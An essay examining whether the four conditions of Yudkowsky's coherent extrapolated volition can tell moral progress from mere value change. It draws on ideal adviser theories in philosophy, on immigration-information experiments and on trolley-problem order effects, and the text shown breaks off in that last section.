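# Coherent extrapolated volition's four conditions as tests of moral progress

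## Judging moral change without knowing where it should lead

Moral progress is a moral improvement in what people value or how they act. Values can also change for the worse, or become neither better nor worse, so anyone who speaks of moral progress needs a way to tell it from other changes in values. Most people rely on values they already hold. They call the abolition of slavery progress because slavery is wrong. A 2004 proposal by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky may offer another way. He proposed that a very advanced AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). None of the four conditions specifies a particular value, such as equality or courage, so they might help distinguish moral progress from mere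 change without anyone first settling which values are correct.

In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an undated entry on Arbital, a reference website he wrote for, Yudkowsky uses a story about the ancient Greeks to explain why such conditions are needed. If the Greeks had had to instruct a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, they would have told it to pursue what they admired, such as glorious deaths in battle. An obedient machine would have gone on arranging those deaths long after anyone stopped wanting them, so it would have been a mistake for the Greeks to fix their own values in place.

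Letting the values change is no better if any change is allowed, because random drift has no tendency to improve them. The machine also can't just adopt whatever people will believe in a thousand years, because its own actions will shape those beliefs and because those people may have ruined their minds. Arbital describes a civilization that tries to modify its own brains and accidentally leaves its members in a state of bliss. They would presumably be very content with the result. Telling the machine to do "what is right" also fails, because the phrase doesn't give it a question it can work on.

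The Greeks have observed that people sometimes change their minds, and they suspect that they might be wrong about something themselves. Yudkowsky wants to build on this. He writes that they need a "sufficiently abstract and meta criterion that describes valid directions of progress". A meta-criterion is a rule for judging which kinds of value change are valid without specifying the values they should end in.

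The Greek example applies to every society, including ours. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the paper that introduced the proposal, Yudkowsky (2004) wonders which of today's ordinary practices later generations will see the way we see slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

### Why a known goal assumes the answer

On Arbital, Yudkowsky objects to defining moral progress as movement toward liberal democratic values, because this presumes we already know where morality should go. Someone might reply that we, unlike the Greeks, do have a good idea of this, and that liberal democratic values are good. But Yudkowsky adds that a person who endorses "liberal democratic values" today would probably want to adjust the definition after more discussion, and would not want to live under the first version for a million years.

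We also have a statistical reason to distrust our sense of having progressed. In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that if we measure progress by closeness to our present values, even a random walk will look like steady improvement. A model in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025) helps show why. It describes a culture by 26 values, each on a scale from −1 to +1. If every value takes an independent random step each century, with mean zero and variance s², then, ignoring the ends of the scale, the expected squared distance between today's values and those of k centuries ago is 26 × s² × k. That distance falls to zero as we approach the present, whichever way the values moved, so an observer in any century would look back and see values moving toward his own.

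Schwitzgebel thinks one could test whether moral change is better than a random walk. If history tends toward moral truth, some values should be "magnetic": societies that hold them should tend to keep them, and societies far from them should tend to drift toward them. Such a survey would be worth having, but it wouldn't show that magnetic values are true. Values might also persist because they help rulers stay in power or because they are pleasant to hold, and the blissed-out civilization would look very stable in the data.

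A more modest goal has the same problem. If moral progress consists only of people helping each other more, then morality at its best is everyone helping everyone all the time. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Yudkowsky quotes, compared this to "a procession of ants following each other around in a circle". We can sensibly ask whether that would be an improvement, so our idea of improvement must contain something besides helping. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016), in *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, makes the underlying logical point with a building site. A passer-by who sees nothing good in the building can still say that the builders have made progress because they finished the first floor, meaning only that they are closer to a goal that somebody values. Calling a change moral progress in the full sense means judging it to be better, and closeness to a goal supports that judgment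 only if the goal is good.

Some rules try to judge moral progress without a goal by looking only at the form of a morality. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, survey several. The best known is the expanding circle, which counts it as progress when moral concern reaches more beings, from the family to the tribe to all humans and perhaps to animals. Another counts it as progress when morality governs more of life and people recognize more obligations. Musschenga and Meynen note that these rules are easy to apply. But the second counts any new taboo as progress, including a taboo on left-handedness. The first does better because most of us already believe that the beings outside the circle deserve to be inside it, and that belief is itself a view of where morality should lead. Musschenga and Meynen say that purely quantitative rules, such as a rising share of right actions,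 also presuppose a substantive view of what is right.

In a lecture abstract from Temple University, the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes progress toward a goal from "pragmatic" progress, which consists in solving some of the problems of one's present state. Pragmatic progress requires no endpoint, but the definition leaves open whose problems count. A slaveholding society that finds a way to prevent revolts could therefore count as making progress, because it has solved one of its problems.

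The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell make the most general case against building today's answers into the definition of moral progress. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they reject what they call determinate fixed-content accounts, which equate moral progress with growing compliance with norms we think we can already identify. Their main premise is that people have often been wrong about morality, and the sources of error (bias, motivated reasoning, beliefs that persist despite correction) are still with us. They argue that this objection holds whatever morality ultimately is. If there are moral facts independent of anyone's reasoning, we have no reason to think we have found them all. If valid norms are instead the ones that some idealized process of reasoning would produce, we can only guess at them, because we never reason under ideal conditions. Calling the norms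 provisional would not help either, they say, since such accounts make doubtful assumptions about content from the start.

Buchanan and Powell also use an argument from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus that bears directly on CEV. Suppose we define progress as getting closer to an ideal society. If the ideal is close to our own society, we can judge it fairly well, but it probably shares our blind spots. If it is remote, we know too little to say that it is ideal. We could avoid both problems by describing the ideal very abstractly, but then many different ideals would fit the description and it would not guide anyone. CEV differs in that it idealizes the judges and leaves the society they would choose unspecified. But a person who knows vastly more than we do is also remote from us, and "a better-informed person" is also an abstract description. Buchanan and Powell settle for an open-ended,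 revisable account of progress.

### The four conditions

Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they were better placed to decide. In an example from Arbital, a friend asks for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if he knew there was no orange juice. His extrapolated self is the hypothetical version of him who knows what is in the refrigerator. CEV applies the same operation to all of humanity and to much harder questions. A machine following CEV would then act where the extrapolated wishes agree.

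Yudkowsky stated the conditions in what he called poetic terms, then explained each one. If we "knew more", we would hold correct beliefs where we now hold false ones. If we "thought faster", we would see what another week of thinking would have shown us; he also uses the phrase to mean thinking smarter. If we were "more the people we wished we were", we would have changed the parts of ourselves that we would change now if we could, such as a hatred we are ashamed of. By "had grown up farther together", he means that the extrapolation should include people's influence on each other rather than model the opinions someone would form alone in a padded cell.

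His sentence continues with four more clauses. The first two limit CEV to cases where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which sets how much agreement a machine needs before it acts. The last two, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", let people's wishes govern how the procedure runs and allow it to rewrite itself. None of the four describes how a person or a society could become a better judge. A test of moral progress can look for agreement in its results.

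Yudkowsky's later account, on Arbital, lists three directions of extrapolation for a single person: more knowledge of facts and likely outcomes, consideration of more arguments, and greater self-knowledge with, "to some degree", greater self-control. Considering more arguments replaces the original condition of thinking faster, and self-knowledge plus self-control replaces the wish to be a better person, which was broader. Growing up together is missing from the list, which is natural because the list is about individuals, but it is also missing from the passage where Yudkowsky says which changes are valid. His only examples there are changes that go with learning new facts and changes that would predictably follow from considering more arguments or understanding ourselves better.

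That passage makes CEV a claim about moral progress as well as a plan for a machine. However, its wording shifts between how a change came about and what would come about if people were better placed, and a change can pass one of these tests while failing the other. In 212, the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free men in Rome's territories. Some historians suspect that he wanted taxes and recruits. Buchanan and Powell call such a change an improvement from a moral point of view, and reserve moral progress "in the robust sense" for changes that involve people's moral capacities. On the hypothetical version of Yudkowsky's rule, Caracalla's motives don't matter, and the edict passes if Romans who knew more and thought longer would have favored it. The hypothetical version is also stricter in one respect, because a society that changes its values after learning something true,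 and because of it, still fails the test if learning the rest would have changed them back.

### A sign of progress, or what makes it progress

Suppose a man gives up beef after learning how cattle live and die, and would stand by the decision however much more he learned and thought. On the evidential reading of the conditions, his willingness to stand by it is a sign of moral progress. Eating beef, on this reading, was wrong all along for some reason independent of his opinions, such as what it does to cattle, and people who know more are more likely to notice. On the constitutive reading, his change is progress because his extrapolated self endorses it, and there was no further fact for him to notice.

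The two readings have different implications if the man instead remains indifferent after learning everything there is to know about cattle and thinking it all through. A defender of the evidential reading can say that he is still mistaken, since a good test sometimes gives the wrong result, while a defender of the constitutive reading has to say that, for this man at least, eating beef is not wrong.

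Yudkowsky's texts support both the evidential and the constitutive reading of CEV. To show how people with opposed values could accept CEV, Arbital describes two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One puts it at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other at 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would accept a compromise figure, but both can agree to let the experimental method decide. This example fits the evidential reading, because the electron's mass doesn't depend on the method used to measure it. But Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* identifies what is right with the result of the extrapolation, and in the 2004 paper Yudkowsky already calls the answer he would give under the four conditions "the right answer". These passages fit the constitutive reading, which resembles ideal adviser theories in academic philosophy. Those theories define a person's good as what a fully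 informed and rational version of that person would want for them.

On the constitutive reading, something does not become right just because we come to approve of it. Arbital gives the example of a pill that would make you think murder is right. According to Arbital, taking it would not make murder right, because "right" refers to the extrapolation of the mind you have now. This definition also ties the standard to one person at one moment. The electron comparison fails here because the physicists are measuring the same thing, while two people may be asking about different extrapolations. Yudkowsky concedes that probably not all humans have the same implicit moral questions.

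Defenders of the evidential reading need grounds for thinking the conditions reliable, and the natural grounds are past cases such as abolition, votes for women, and the end of the cruelest punishments. But they will pick those cases by their present values, so the worry about the random walk returns. I do not think anyone has a conclusive reply. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky expects most readers to accept that the growing acceptance of homosexuality was a real improvement, and says his disagreement with those who are unmoved by the example is too deep for his argument to persuade them. Defenders of the constitutive reading need no track record, but they must explain why an extrapolated self has authority over the actual one. One attempt is pure proceduralism, the view that an outcome is right just because the right procedure produced it.

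### Four questions for each condition

A condition that every value change satisfies can't test moral progress, so we should ask what each condition rules out. The easy cases are changes that bypass a person's judgment. Arbital mentions spiral patterns of pixels that "effectively hack a human brain", and aims to separate valid arguments from arguments that merely change our minds. A useful condition should also rule out some changes that real societies went through, preferably including some that their members were proud of.

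*Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007), an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, offers a good way to check whether we can state the condition without the destination. He imagines a telephone to Archimedes that transmits the method behind your advice instead of the words. If you recommend votes for women because your culture approves of them, Archimedes hears a recommendation of whatever his culture approves of, such as a virtuous tyrant. If you construct a clever argument toward equality, he hears a clever argument for the privileges of rich landowners. Advice is useful to him only if its method could have moved someone who did not yet know where it led. The first people to turn against slavery did not begin by looking for arguments against it. "Learn more facts" seems to pass this test. "Become more humane" does not, because Archimedes would fill in his own idea of humanity. But Yudkowsky admits that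 even "know more" seems value-laden, and the more a condition rules out, the more likely it is that the condition depends on someone's values.

Even a well-stated condition may not give a definite verdict. The extrapolated self's opinion might depend on which facts he learned first, so that there are several answers. Or there might be one answer that we cannot find, which is the difficulty Buchanan and Powell raise for every idealized procedure. The second failure is less serious, because a standard can be correct even if it is hard to apply. If there are several answers, the standard may approve both a change and its reversal, and so fail to distinguish between them.

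The final question is why the verdict should count as *better*. It is a psychological fact that a better-informed person would endorse some change, and the building site shows how far such a fact can be from a judgment of value. Yudkowsky imagines the Greeks running CEV, looking at the result before it takes effect, and recoiling from a future without glorious deaths. They could be told that they would choose this future themselves if they knew more and had thought longer. A Greek might accept that prediction and still ask why he should defer to a version of himself who has stopped caring about glory.

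## Knowing more

People apply the first of Yudkowsky's conditions to each other every day. Yudkowsky introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knew this and wanted to help Fred would hesitate to give him box A.

Suppose Fred values the diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A and a 30% chance that it is in box B. Box A is then worth 0.7 to him and box B is worth 0.3, so he chooses box A. The diamond is actually in box B. If we correct only this belief, box A is worth 0 to him and box B is worth 1, so he switches boxes. He would have no reason to resent the correction, because it changes his choice of box without changing how much he values the diamond.

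Yudkowsky describes in four ways what is wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would predictably wish he had chosen box B, and would have been content if he had. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and asked for box A only because he guessed wrong. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. All four descriptions favor box B for Fred, but they can favor different choices for a person whose wants change along the way, because he may end up content with something he never wanted.

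Many moral changes resemble Fred's. Villagers who burn a woman because they think she killed their cattle by witchcraft want to protect their herds and punish whoever harms them. If they learned that a disease had killed the cattle, they would leave her alone without having to care about anything new. Most people would call this moral progress, at least in practice. The advice "Find out what killed the cattle" would also come through the telephone call to Archimedes intact.

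But correcting a false belief can also help someone do harm. Suppose a tyrant wants his critics dead and thinks they are hiding in the north when they are in the south. If he learns the truth, he will send his soldiers south, and his informed self would approve of the new orders, just as an informed Fred approves of box B. When better information only helps people get what they already want, the result is as good or as bad as their aims. Knowing more can distinguish moral progress from mere efficiency only if it can change some of those aims.

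### What counts as knowing more

Yudkowsky's explanation of the condition covers only false beliefs. Philosophers who use similar conditions disagree about whether correcting those is enough. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required a completely accurate imagination. Full-information theories require the person to know everything relevant about the options.

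The man who gave up beef shows how much these requirements differ. He might have believed that cattle feel no pain, in which case he only needed someone to correct him. He might never have thought about slaughterhouses, in which case he needed information, since he had no false belief to correct. Or he might have known all the figures for years and changed his mind only when he watched an animal die, because until then he hadn't known what it was like.

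Sobel gives a simpler case of this last kind. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, even though he would love it. A complete chemical analysis probably wouldn't help him. He has to taste it, or imagine the taste accurately. Langkau, in *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness*, distinguishes vivid mental images from vivid imaginative experiences. A man could picture a slaughterhouse sharply without imagining what it would be like to be led into one.

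Having full information is a much more extreme condition than having no false beliefs. Yudkowsky illustrates this with another version of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Before he could design one, he would need years of education, including answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible Freds would probably come out of this education with different designs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of those Freds as himself. Yudkowsky calls the variety of possible results *spread*, and the difficulty of explaining a result to today's Fred *distance*. Telling Fred which box holds the diamond creates almost no spread or distance.

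Yudkowsky responds by giving very distant selves more power to forbid than to command. If our remote successors would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, he would take that as a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not as a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. This is a sensible precaution for a machine that has to act. As a guide to moral progress, it suggests giving more weight to an informed self whose reasons we could follow.

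### From Sidgwick to Railton

The idea behind this condition is much older than CEV. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick connected a person's good with what that person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of getting it. Such a forecast would include what an outcome would feel like as well as what it would be.

Richard Brandt turned this into a psychological procedure, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is considering a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after going through this process.

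Brandt's procedure could change more than a person's choice of means. Someone bitten by a dog as a child may fear every dog he meets. He doesn't fear them as a means to anything, and the fear may fade if he keeps reminding himself that most dogs are harmless. In much the same way, a person could lose a disgust for foreigners that he picked up from his parents, and that would change his values.

But it is unclear why surviving the procedure should make a desire rational. Adrian Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning, so his method would at most separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. Repeated exposure can also endanger moral progress by weakening good responses along with bad ones. A soldier who sees many people die may stop being upset by it. If his pity would not survive vivid and repeated reminders of what death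 is like, Brandt's test seems to count the pity as irrational.

In 1986, Peter Railton changed the question to what a fully and vividly informed version of someone would want his *actual* self to want. This form gave ideal adviser theories their name, and it avoids a problem. People who already knew who had committed every crime would have no use for trials, but it would be absurd to conclude that trials are useless to us. Informed advisers would take our ignorance into account and recommend that we keep trials.

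Loeb (1995) writes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that full-information theories are attractive partly because they connect a person's good to his own motivations. If his good had no connection to anything that could move him, it would be hard to see why he should care about it. Railton called a view without such a connection "intolerably alienated". The Greek who recoils from a future without glorious deaths therefore has some reason to listen to his better-informed self, who started with the same wishes and has only learned more.

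That reason has limits because these are theories of what is good for a person. Sobel (2017) defends grounding a person's good in that person's own desires, but accepts in *How to be a Subjectivist* that desires are not a plausible ground for morality. A mine owner's informed self might correctly tell him that sending children down the mine benefits the owner. To learn whether the practice is right, we would have to consult his informed wishes about how people should treat children. CEV includes those wishes, but we would have to hope that information improves them too.

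### Can one judge know every life?

Sobel has also made some of the best-known objections to full-information theories. Gwern's *Against Utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument of Sobel's 1994 paper on the subject. The argument begins with the assumption that some lives can be judged only by living them. Your informed self would therefore have to live many lives to know which would be best for you.

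If the judge lived the lives one after another, each would affect how he experienced the next. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't discover what it would be like to have this one as his first, so a judge who tries every possible first kiss will misjudge nearly all of them.

Sobel then considers giving the judge amnesia. The judge lives one life and forgets it, lives the next one with a fresh mind, and gets all his memories back at the end. But he now remembers each life from a point of view that he didn't have while living it. Remembering thirty years as a monk, along with a thousand other lives, may be very different from being a monk. It might also drive him mad. (Sobel has a further worry, that informed selves at different times would give conflicting advice.)

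Gwern replies that this argument requires the judge to be infallible, which is more than we ask of any other way of making moral decisions. If we allow the judge to make mistakes, an amnesiac's occasional contradictions matter less. Among the other replies Gwern collects, Murphy (1999) thinks a theory that required less information might escape the objection. Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can know what a life is like without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it.

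These replies help only the evidential reading, which can tolerate some errors by the judge. On the constitutive reading, there is no correct answer apart from his verdict, so if restoring his memories in a different order would change that verdict, we need a reason to prefer one order to the other.

The same difficulty arises when the judge has to compare societies. Someone raised among warriors and someone raised among pacifists would each have trouble appreciating the other's life, and someone who had somehow been raised among both would be unlike anyone in either society. Rosati (1995) makes this point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* as part of a broader attack on the common idea that we could judge our options well if we had enough information about all of them at once.

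Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's article describes two objections. The first concerns a person who freely points out her friends' failings. Her informed adviser needs empathy to appreciate how much this hurts them, but if she has no empathy herself, the adviser's recommendations may not matter to her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. To appreciate a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" equally well, the adviser would have to change personality so completely for each that it would have none of its own with which to choose between them.

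Norlin does not think Rosati has shown that such an adviser is impossible, and he suggests that Rosati might accept a weaker theory, in which a person's adviser knows only what that person is capable of knowing. This may be a reasonable way to decide what would be good for the person, but it is a poor way to judge her morally, because it excuses her from considering the facts she is bad at taking in. For example, her adviser would not have to consider any of her friends' feelings that she is incapable of understanding.

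Loeb raises a similar problem about whole societies. If the relevant information is only what science has established by a person's own time, the standard depends implausibly on when that person lives. A society that harmed people because it followed the best available but mistaken medical theory would meet this standard. Without that limit, the judge would again need almost unlimited knowledge, which Sobel and Rosati doubted one judge could hold.

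Velleman's objection to Brandt would apply even to a judge with a perfect memory. The medium used to present a fact can affect what a person wants after learning it. The Greeks could learn about a battle from a list of the dead, from a poem about the bravest of them, or from the surgeon who treated the wounded. All three accounts could be true, but a young man might want to fight if he heard only the poem and not if he heard only the surgeon. Brandt says that the facts should be "ideally" vivid, but this doesn't determine which account is ideal.

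We could give the young man all three accounts, but he would still have to hear them in some order and with some emphasis. We also can't choose the best account by how close it is to the experience itself, because the victor, the dying man and the dying man's mother all experience the battle differently. A defender of full information could reply that the young man needs to know about all of these experiences. That seems right, and it rules out some obviously one-sided presentations, but we still wouldn't know how much each experience should count when they conflict.

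### When experience changes the judge

Experience causes a further problem when it changes the person who is supposed to learn from it. Someone who has never taken heroin does not know what it is like, but if he takes it for long enough to find out, he may want it more than anything else. A version of him who knew more would then want heroin, but it would be a mistake to conclude that heroin is good for him.

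Two of the ways of describing Fred's mistake give different results for the addict. The addict may be content with heroin and sorry when he has to go without it, much as Fred would be content with box B. But Fred already wanted the diamond, while the addict did not start out wanting heroin. Sobel considers it arbitrary to give special authority to whatever a person desires while on heroin. It would be like privileging what someone desires on Tuesdays, or while wearing a hat, because none of these desires reveals what the person really cares about.

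Yudkowsky has replied to Sobel's objections with a version of the heroin case about himself. He does not want a machine to give him heroin just because a future, addicted Yudkowsky would think it was a great idea. He thinks people should judge a future experience by their *present* values. They can take into account that they would enjoy it and would have new desires that could be satisfied, but they don't have to adopt those desires at full strength. He admits that this moves some of the difficulty elsewhere, because we still have to explain how people can care about their future selves without taking on all their impulses.

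The experience machine is a harder case. In Robert Nozick's thought experiment, a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or having loyal friends, though none of it really happens. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, calls it probably the most famous of the examples that lead most philosophers to think well-being depends on more than mental states. Suppose everyone who spends a month in the machine comes out wanting to return for good. They know what the machine is like, unlike the people who refuse to enter. Have the users discovered how good it is, or has the machine changed what they care about?

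To tell whether a preference comes from knowing what an experience is like or from the experience's effect on desire, we can ask people who remember the experience but no longer feel that effect. Some people who have recovered from heroin addiction remember very well how the drug felt and no longer want it. If they advise others to stay away, the craving probably caused their earlier enthusiasm, since they have lost the craving but kept the knowledge. We could also ask people who left the experience machine ten years ago. However, some of them might calmly say that they still prefer it, and we could then dismiss their preference only by relying on the values of people who had never tried it.

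Relying on present values also has a drawback. The Greeks love glorious death, so if they judge life in a peaceful society by their present values, they may say that comfort would soften them and that their contentment would be no better than an addict's. A cruel landlord could use the same reasoning to dismiss any sympathy he gained from a year as one of his tenants. Yudkowsky needs present values to have enough authority for people to reject heroin, but if they have much more than that, people can also reject the experiences through which they would come to see that they were wrong.

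### What happens when people learn the facts

These arguments concern people who know far more than anyone does. Researchers have also studied what happens when real people learn a few facts, most thoroughly with attitudes to immigration. ESRI's Irish study *The role of misperceptions in attitudes to immigration* (2026) examines how people's perceptions of immigration relate to their attitudes toward it. The two could be related because false beliefs make people hostile, or because hostile people more readily believe bad things. An experiment can help separate these explanations by correcting the beliefs of some participants, chosen at random, and comparing their attitudes with those of the other participants.

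In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) report seven such experiments that they ran over 11 years. In each, they told a random part of a nationally representative sample of Americans the correct size of the immigrant population. People usually guess far too high. In an earlier study that John Sides describes on the political science site Good Authority, Americans put the foreign-born at 28% of the population when the true figure was 12%.

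According to Sides's summary, reprinted in Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018), estimates of the immigrant population in one experiment fell by 6 points among people who saw the right number and by 11 points among people whose own guess the researchers explicitly corrected. But the information did not consistently change people's views on the effects of immigration, or whether they wanted more or less of it.

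In *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants*, a summary of their 2020 paper, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal report a larger effect when they corrected more beliefs. In two survey experiments in the United States with the same design, they gave half of the participants five statistics about immigrants, including their number and their rates of unemployment and imprisonment. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* reports that participants who saw the statistics became more supportive of legal immigrants and were less likely to say that immigrants had done the country more harm than good over the previous ten years. The effect lasted at least a month and came mostly from Republicans and people who had opposed immigration beforehand.

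The two results are compatible. If a man opposes immigration because he thinks immigrants commit a lot of crime, telling him how many are in prison addresses his reason, while telling him there are fewer immigrants than he thought does not. *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants* similarly concludes that information about the size of the group alone is not enough to change attitudes.

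A survey of 19,000 people in 13 countries seems to contradict this. According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, half of the respondents learned the true share of immigrants in their country before saying whether there were too many. In most of the countries, these people gave substantially fewer anti-immigrant answers. But the answer depends partly on how many immigrants people think there are. Someone who thinks 15% would be acceptable, and who learns that the real figure is 12% and not the 25% he had assumed, will change his answer without liking immigrants any better.

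Later studies have similar findings. *Immigration is difficult* reports that ignorance of the legal immigration process is widespread across political groups, and suggests that teaching Americans how hard the process is has more promise than disputing their settled beliefs about the number or effects of immigrants. The preprint *Information about Immigrants’ Deservingness Reduces Misperceptions and Opposition to Immigration*, whose first study had 474 participants, reports that it helped to tell people about immigrants' efforts to contribute and to overcome hardship.

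New facts do not always change people's conclusions. The 2024 working paper *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* describes people who received the true figures on immigrants' use of welfare and changed the standard they judged by instead of their attitudes. They may have been reasoning badly, or welfare may never have been their real reason.

None of these experiments gave people nearly as much knowledge as CEV requires, so the weak results don't show that fully informed people would keep their attitudes. The stronger results support CEV less than they seem to. Like Fred, a man who dislikes criminals and warms to immigrants when he learns how few of them are in prison still has the values he started with. The researchers also chose which facts to present, and five other true statistics might have made people more hostile.

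### Beyond mistakes about means

Sobel gives the best argument that information can properly correct ends as well as means. He says that if you want something for its own sake but would lose interest on learning what it is really like, then in a sense you wanted only what you falsely imagined it to be. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage that the two of them could not have.

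A Greek's love of glorious death may rest on a mistake about what such a death involves. He may picture a quick end, a grateful city and a song that people will sing for centuries. Then he learns that dying usually takes days, that it stinks, and that almost nobody's name gets into the song. If he no longer wants such a death, he has given up something he valued for its own sake because he learned he was wrong about what it was. We can explain why this change in his values is a correction without first deciding that glory is worthless.

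But another Greek might learn all of this and still want to die in battle. Philosophers have imagined stranger cases, such as John Rawls's man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Derek Parfit's person who has no wish to avoid future agony even after ideal deliberation. These people need not be wrong about any fact. Sobel thinks the same of many immoral people, whose conduct seems to him mean and selfish but not necessarily incoherent.

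A torturer is the most troubling example, because he may need to know what pain is like to do his work well. If he imagined his victim's suffering more accurately, he might be horrified and stop, or he might enjoy it more. In the second case he wants the suffering as it really is, so no further fact about it will show him that he is mistaken. If CEV counts against him, it must be because of one of its other conditions.

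## Thinking faster and weighing more arguments

The second condition concerns people who know the relevant facts but haven't thought them through. A torturer who imagines pain accurately has no further facts to learn about it, but he may never have thought hard about what he knows. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, she would see from what she already knew that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough, and would prefer the simpler plan.

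Speed alone adds little, and it matters mostly because people get tired, lose interest or die before they finish thinking. A mind that runs seven times as fast does a week's thinking in a day, but a slower one would reach the same conclusion by the end of the week. Yudkowsky extends "thinking faster" to include thinking *smarter*, a much larger change, by which he means simple enhancements of a person's existing mental processes, such as more neurons. If an argument is too long for someone to hold in her head, more weeks won't help her. A smarter version of her might grasp it at once but be unable to explain it to her, which would put a lot of distance between them.

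The later account on Arbital emphasizes speed less and arguments more. In it, a person considers more of the possible arguments and assesses whether they are valid. For example, someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The talk could help him more than a week of thinking alone, because the other person may raise a point he would never have thought of.

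A better plan for getting bananas changes only the means. In the case of the Capulets, the man may have wanted revenge for its own sake, and if so, the argument has changed one of his ends.

### What consistency can settle

The clearest way for reasoning to change someone's ends is by exposing a contradiction. Suppose Giovanni thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown in front of him to save his expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy such a suit when he could have used the money to save a child far away. And he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These three views can't all be true. (Peter Singer's well-known argument for giving to charity puts many people in this position.)

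Suppose Giovanni is 95% confident in the first view, 80% in the second and 70% in the third. These probabilities add up to 2.45, which is the number of views he should expect to be true. But at most two of them can be true, so his confidence has to fall by at least 45 percentage points in total. The arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide that reduction among the three views.

He could give up the first view and let children drown, give up the second and stop buying expensive suits, or give up the third and look for a difference between the cases. Any of these would make him consistent. If consistency were all that mattered, becoming callous would be as good a correction as becoming generous.

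Suppose Giovanni would give up the third view, the one he is least sure of. CEV could take this into account, but we couldn't tell from CEV whether he has noticed something real or just likes suits.

More argument may help here. If Giovanni says that the difference is distance, we can ask whether he could ignore a child on the other side of the world whom he could save by pressing a button. If he says that many other people could help the distant child, we can add ten bystanders to the pond, none of whom helps. If he rejects every difference he can think of, he will have to take the third view seriously again, and the second will start to look doubtful. He will then understand his own values better without having learned anything new about ponds or charities. But each step requires him to judge a new case, and someone who thought he could walk away as long as the ten bystanders did the same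 would reach a different conclusion.

Yudkowsky allows that there could be a moral argument so compelling that anyone who heard it with an open mind would have to accept it. CEV would find such an argument if it existed, but he doubts that it does.

Preferences can be inconsistent too. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If she pays a penny for each swap to a pizza she prefers, after three swaps she will have her original pizza and three fewer pennies. We could help her by explaining circular preferences and asking what she wants now. But Arbital says her answer might vary wildly with the wording of the explanation, and suggests a simpler method in that case, such as letting her choose from all three at once. That is adequate for pizza, but if someone's view of killing varied with the wording in the same way,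 we could hardly say that the explanation had corrected it.

### Philosophers on the trolley problem

Views about killing vary in this way, even among people who think about them for a living. In Switch, one version of the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, another version, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path. Most people think pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar.

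In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented pairs of cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People who saw Push first tended to condemn both actions equally. People who saw Switch first were more likely to accept flipping the switch and still condemn the push. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the comparison groups.

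The order of the cases also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. After the cases, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. According to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a philosophy PhD and a competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

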